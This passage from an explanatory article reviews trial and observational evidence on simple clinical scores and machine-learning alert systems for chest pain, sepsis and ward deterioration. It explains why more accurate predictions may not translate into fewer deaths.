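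Trials of chest-pain scores conflict in a similar way. The HEART score gives up to 2 points each for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin. *The HEART Pathway Randomized Trial* (Mahler and colleagues, 2015) compared the score plus a second troponin test with usual care in 282 patients at one US hospital. Doctors sent 40% of patients in the pathway group home early, compared with 18% under usual care, and none of the patients the pathway cleared for early discharge had a serious heart problem within 30 days. But when Poldervaart and colleagues introduced the score in nine Dutch hospitals, it was safe but didn't significantly reduce admissions or tests, because doctors often hesitated to send low-risk patients home.

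Early warning scores have a harder task because they are meant to prevent deaths, not just unnecessary tests. The American Heart Association and the Society of Critical Care Medicine both recommend them. Yet a Cochrane review concluded that conventional scores and response teams may make little or no difference to deaths or cardiac arrests on adult wards, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The review covered 11 studies with 666,131 patients (*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*). Because it assessed scores and teams as one kind of intervention, the apparent lack of benefit could be due to inaccurate scores, ineffective teams or both.

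The largest recent trial of a simple alert had a more encouraging but less certain result. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested qSOFA alerts on wards in five Saudi hospitals. In this stepped-wedge trial, all the wards started without the alerts and switched to them in random order. The software checked for two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. On wards that had switched, it alerted nurses and doctors and led them through a sepsis assessment.

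Critical Care Reviews reports results for 60,055 patients. Of these, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days with the alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%), or about one death avoided for every 206 patients screened.

The adjustment matters because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Wards gained the alerts as the pandemic went on, and 11.8% of patients with alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Equal death rates in a sicker group could well mean that the alerts helped, but another way of adjusting for the pandemic might have given a different result. There were also signs of harm. With the alerts, the odds of a cardiac arrest call were 24% higher, the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher, and the odds of a *C. difficile*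 infection, a common complication of antibiotics, were 30% higher.

### Trials of complex models

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies that compared ordinary care with care in which clinicians used an AI system on live adult patients. It found nine, six of them randomised. Care usually became faster or more thorough, but there was much less evidence that patients did better. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of them was randomised. In that trial, the benefit was concentrated in patients whom the algorithm had rated as high-risk, which is where one would expect an alert to help.

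One of the randomised trials tested a sepsis warning in an emergency department. Patients whose clinicians saw the warning got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the model as Epic's. The trial took place in 2019, so it used the first version, which performed poorly in Michigan. The warning also went automatically to a pharmacist who could speed up the antibiotics, and the pharmacist's involvement may have mattered more than the model's accuracy.

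*The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* cites a trial of another sepsis model, InSight, in intensive care. Hospital mortality was 9.0% with InSight (6 deaths) and 21.3% without it (16 deaths). The trial had only 142 patients, and a difference this large is probably due partly to chance rather than entirely to the alert.

Two trials of models that predict general deterioration had different results. In CoMET, a screen showed each patient's changing risk without requiring any response, and outcomes did not improve. In CONCERN, published in 2025, a model used patterns in nurses' records, such as extra observations at night, to warn the whole care team. The risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower with the warnings. Kim and colleagues caution that researchers tested the CONCERN model largely in the hospitals where they had developed it,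 so other hospitals may see a smaller benefit.

Complex models may be most useful when the data needed for a simple score aren't available. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied Swedish ambulance dispatchers who had more waiting patients than free ambulances. The dispatchers couldn't use NEWS2, a simple score, because nobody had yet measured the patients' vital signs. A boosted model with 2,367 predictors, most of them words from call notes and answers to the nurses' questions, suggested which patient should get an ambulance first.

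In 1,245 such situations, the patient who turned out to have the highest NEWS2 score got the first ambulance 68.3% of the time with the model and 62.5% without it. The odds ratio was 1.28, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.63, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations. Sending the ambulance to the sicker patient is sensible, but the main result doesn't show whether anyone recovered better because of it.

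### Studies without randomisation

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated a programme on four wards of one US hospital. When a patient's Epic Deterioration Index was above a set threshold, the system alerted their nurse and doctor, who then followed a shared plan. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the threshold. These patients should be nearly alike except for the alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the programme.

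Among 963 patients near the threshold, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in escalations (calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests). The interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be tiny or very large, and the estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Some of the fall may reflect a change in who responded, because a nurse and doctor who had already met to discuss a patient had less reason to call the rapid response team.

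At Yale New Haven, the same index had ranked patients less well than NEWS. A mediocre model may therefore still help if staff have a good plan for responding to it, and a hospital might get a similar benefit by using the same plan with NEWS.

Most other studies compared periods, hospitals or groups of patients. The table includes two more American sepsis systems, TREWS and COMPOSER. The figures for Advance Alert Monitor come from Taj and colleagues, and those for COMPOSER from *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes DeepCARS, a Korean neural network. The last row, from *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), is a simpler system that sent abnormal vital signs to a response team.

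| System | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | 19 hospitals, some with the system and some still waiting for it | 16% lower within 30 days of an alert |
| TREWS | Sepsis patients whose alert staff did or did not confirm within three hours | 3.3 percentage points lower if confirmed |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | 1.9 percentage points lower among sepsis patients |
| DeepCARS | Three hospitals that adopted it at different times | 15% lower |
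| Automated vital-sign alerts | Before and after in two areas of a British hospital | 6.5%, down from 8.1% |

The TREWS comparison is the least convincing, because clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with complex or unusual symptoms, and these patients may be harder to save however quickly staff respond. An earlier DeepCARS study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness, because it also compares patients by whether clinicians responded to the alert. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of patients when clinicians had responded and in 2.07% when they had not.

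The fall in deaths in the COMPOSER study seems too large for the measured change in care to explain alone. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose by 5 percentage points. To account for a 1.9-point fall in mortality, the treatments would have to have prevented the deaths of 38% of the additional patients who received them. Some of the fall may have come from earlier treatment within the recommended time limits, or from changes unrelated to the model.

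Advance Alert Monitor has better evidence, since its researchers could compare hospitals with and without it. But specially trained nurses reviewed its scores remotely, so the study measured the combined effect of the nurses and the model. The model has far too many inputs for staff to add up by hand on a ward, but it is still a logistic regression, so its success is no evidence that more complex models benefit patients.

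The British result shows that simple alerts can look effective in a before-and-after study too. During the alert period, the number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation also rose, from 99 to 135. Such orders can spare dying patients futile treatment, but when researchers count only arrests in which staff attempt resuscitation, more orders will lower the count even if no more patients survive.

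### Simple against complex for the same decision

No completed trial appears to have randomly assigned a simple or a complex model for the same decision and established which saved more lives. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies of sepsis alerts, 30 of them not randomised. Compared with usual care, deaths were 44% lower with machine-learning alerts and 27% lower with rule-based alerts. However, the two kinds of alert were tested in different studies at different hospitals, and the intervals around these estimates are wide enough for chance to explain the difference.

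A Thai trial came closer. It randomly assigned emergency staff to use either a machine-learning sepsis alert or ordinary monitoring, which used qSOFA or MEWS according to *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. Faster antibiotics are a real improvement in care, but the trial is not among the studies in which Taj and colleagues found fewer deaths.

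The best test so far is Kim and colleagues' trial, VITAL-MD, which finished recruiting in March 2026 and should report in 2027. Four Korean hospitals switched in random order from conventional early warning scores to DeepCARS, a neural network that uses only four vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature) and how they have changed since admission. The response teams stayed the same, and the researchers set each hospital's threshold to produce about as many alerts as before. If fewer patients have cardiac arrests, the model is therefore a much more likely cause than extra staff or alerts.

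Its design still has weaknesses. The main analysis covers only patients whom DeepCARS flags at least once. If DeepCARS misses someone whom a conventional score would have caught, that person's cardiac arrest won't count against DeepCARS in the main result, although a secondary analysis will compare patients with and without a flag. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes DeepCARS. The researchers also planned for a 40% fall in cardiac arrests among flagged patients, which is optimistic given the 21% in the study of three hospitals. They expected to include nearly 73,000 patients, and detecting an effect half as large generally takes about four times as many.

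### Why an accurate prediction may not help

A better model can improve outcomes only for patients whose care it changes. In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, the model flagged 80 of the 100 who deteriorated. Suppose staff are already worried about 50 of those 80, and the alert comes too late for 10 of the other 30. If treatment helps one in five of the remaining 20, the model improves outcomes for four patients.

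If a more accurate model flagged 85 of the 100 and everything else stayed in proportion, it would help 4.25 patients, or one more in every 4,000. If the hospital kept the old model but responded faster, so that 5 alerts came too late instead of 10, it would help 5 patients. These numbers are invented, but they show why a trial could easily miss the benefit of a higher AUROC. The main gain from a more accurate model may be fewer false alarms, which saves staff time even if deaths don't fall.

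Late alerts are a problem. In the Californian hospitals that Liu and colleagues studied, patients who died or went to intensive care had first reached a NEWS of 6 a median of 5.7 hours earlier, and for a quarter of them the gap was 3.1 hours or less. In that time, staff have to notice the score, examine the patient, order treatment and perhaps find a bed. Some hospitals can't keep a team to do this. Two of the six considered for VITAL-MD had to drop out because they had closed their response teams to save money.

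An alert may also repeat what staff already know, as alerts from Epic's first sepsis model often did at Michigan. But a warning based on one person's suspicion can still be useful to someone else. CONCERN relies on signs that a nurse is worried, and it may help by passing that worry on to a doctor who has not seen the patient.

Even a prompt response helps only if the treatment works and the right patients get it. Medicom's *Can information technology improve guideline adherence in sepsis care* describes a trial of automated alerts for suspected sepsis. Patients in the alert group were more likely to receive recommended care, but deaths within 28 days did not differ between groups. Many patients stopped antibiotics early or had negative cultures, which suggests that some never had sepsis.

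Most models learn from patients whom doctors have already treated, so their predictions can mislead anyone deciding whether to treat. The asthma error in the pneumonia models is one example. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives another, from a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. If a doctor changes only the entry for tablets to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%, but stopping the tablets would not protect her. The prediction falls because people who take the tablets tend to have had high blood pressure for years, and the model has no other record of that history.

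Leaving treatment out of the model doesn't solve the problem. QRISK3's developers ignored statins that people started after their first assessment, so its estimates depend on doctors continuing to prescribe statins much as they did then. Some people may have a low estimate partly because similar people went on to take a statin, yet a doctor could use that estimate to decide they don't need one.

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that models for treatment decisions estimate two risks for each patient, one with the treatment and one without it. To estimate both, developers need suitable data and explicit assumptions about why some patients received the treatment and others did not. They need these even when the model is a readable equation, as with the New Zealand model and QRISK3, which are both regressions with published coefficients.
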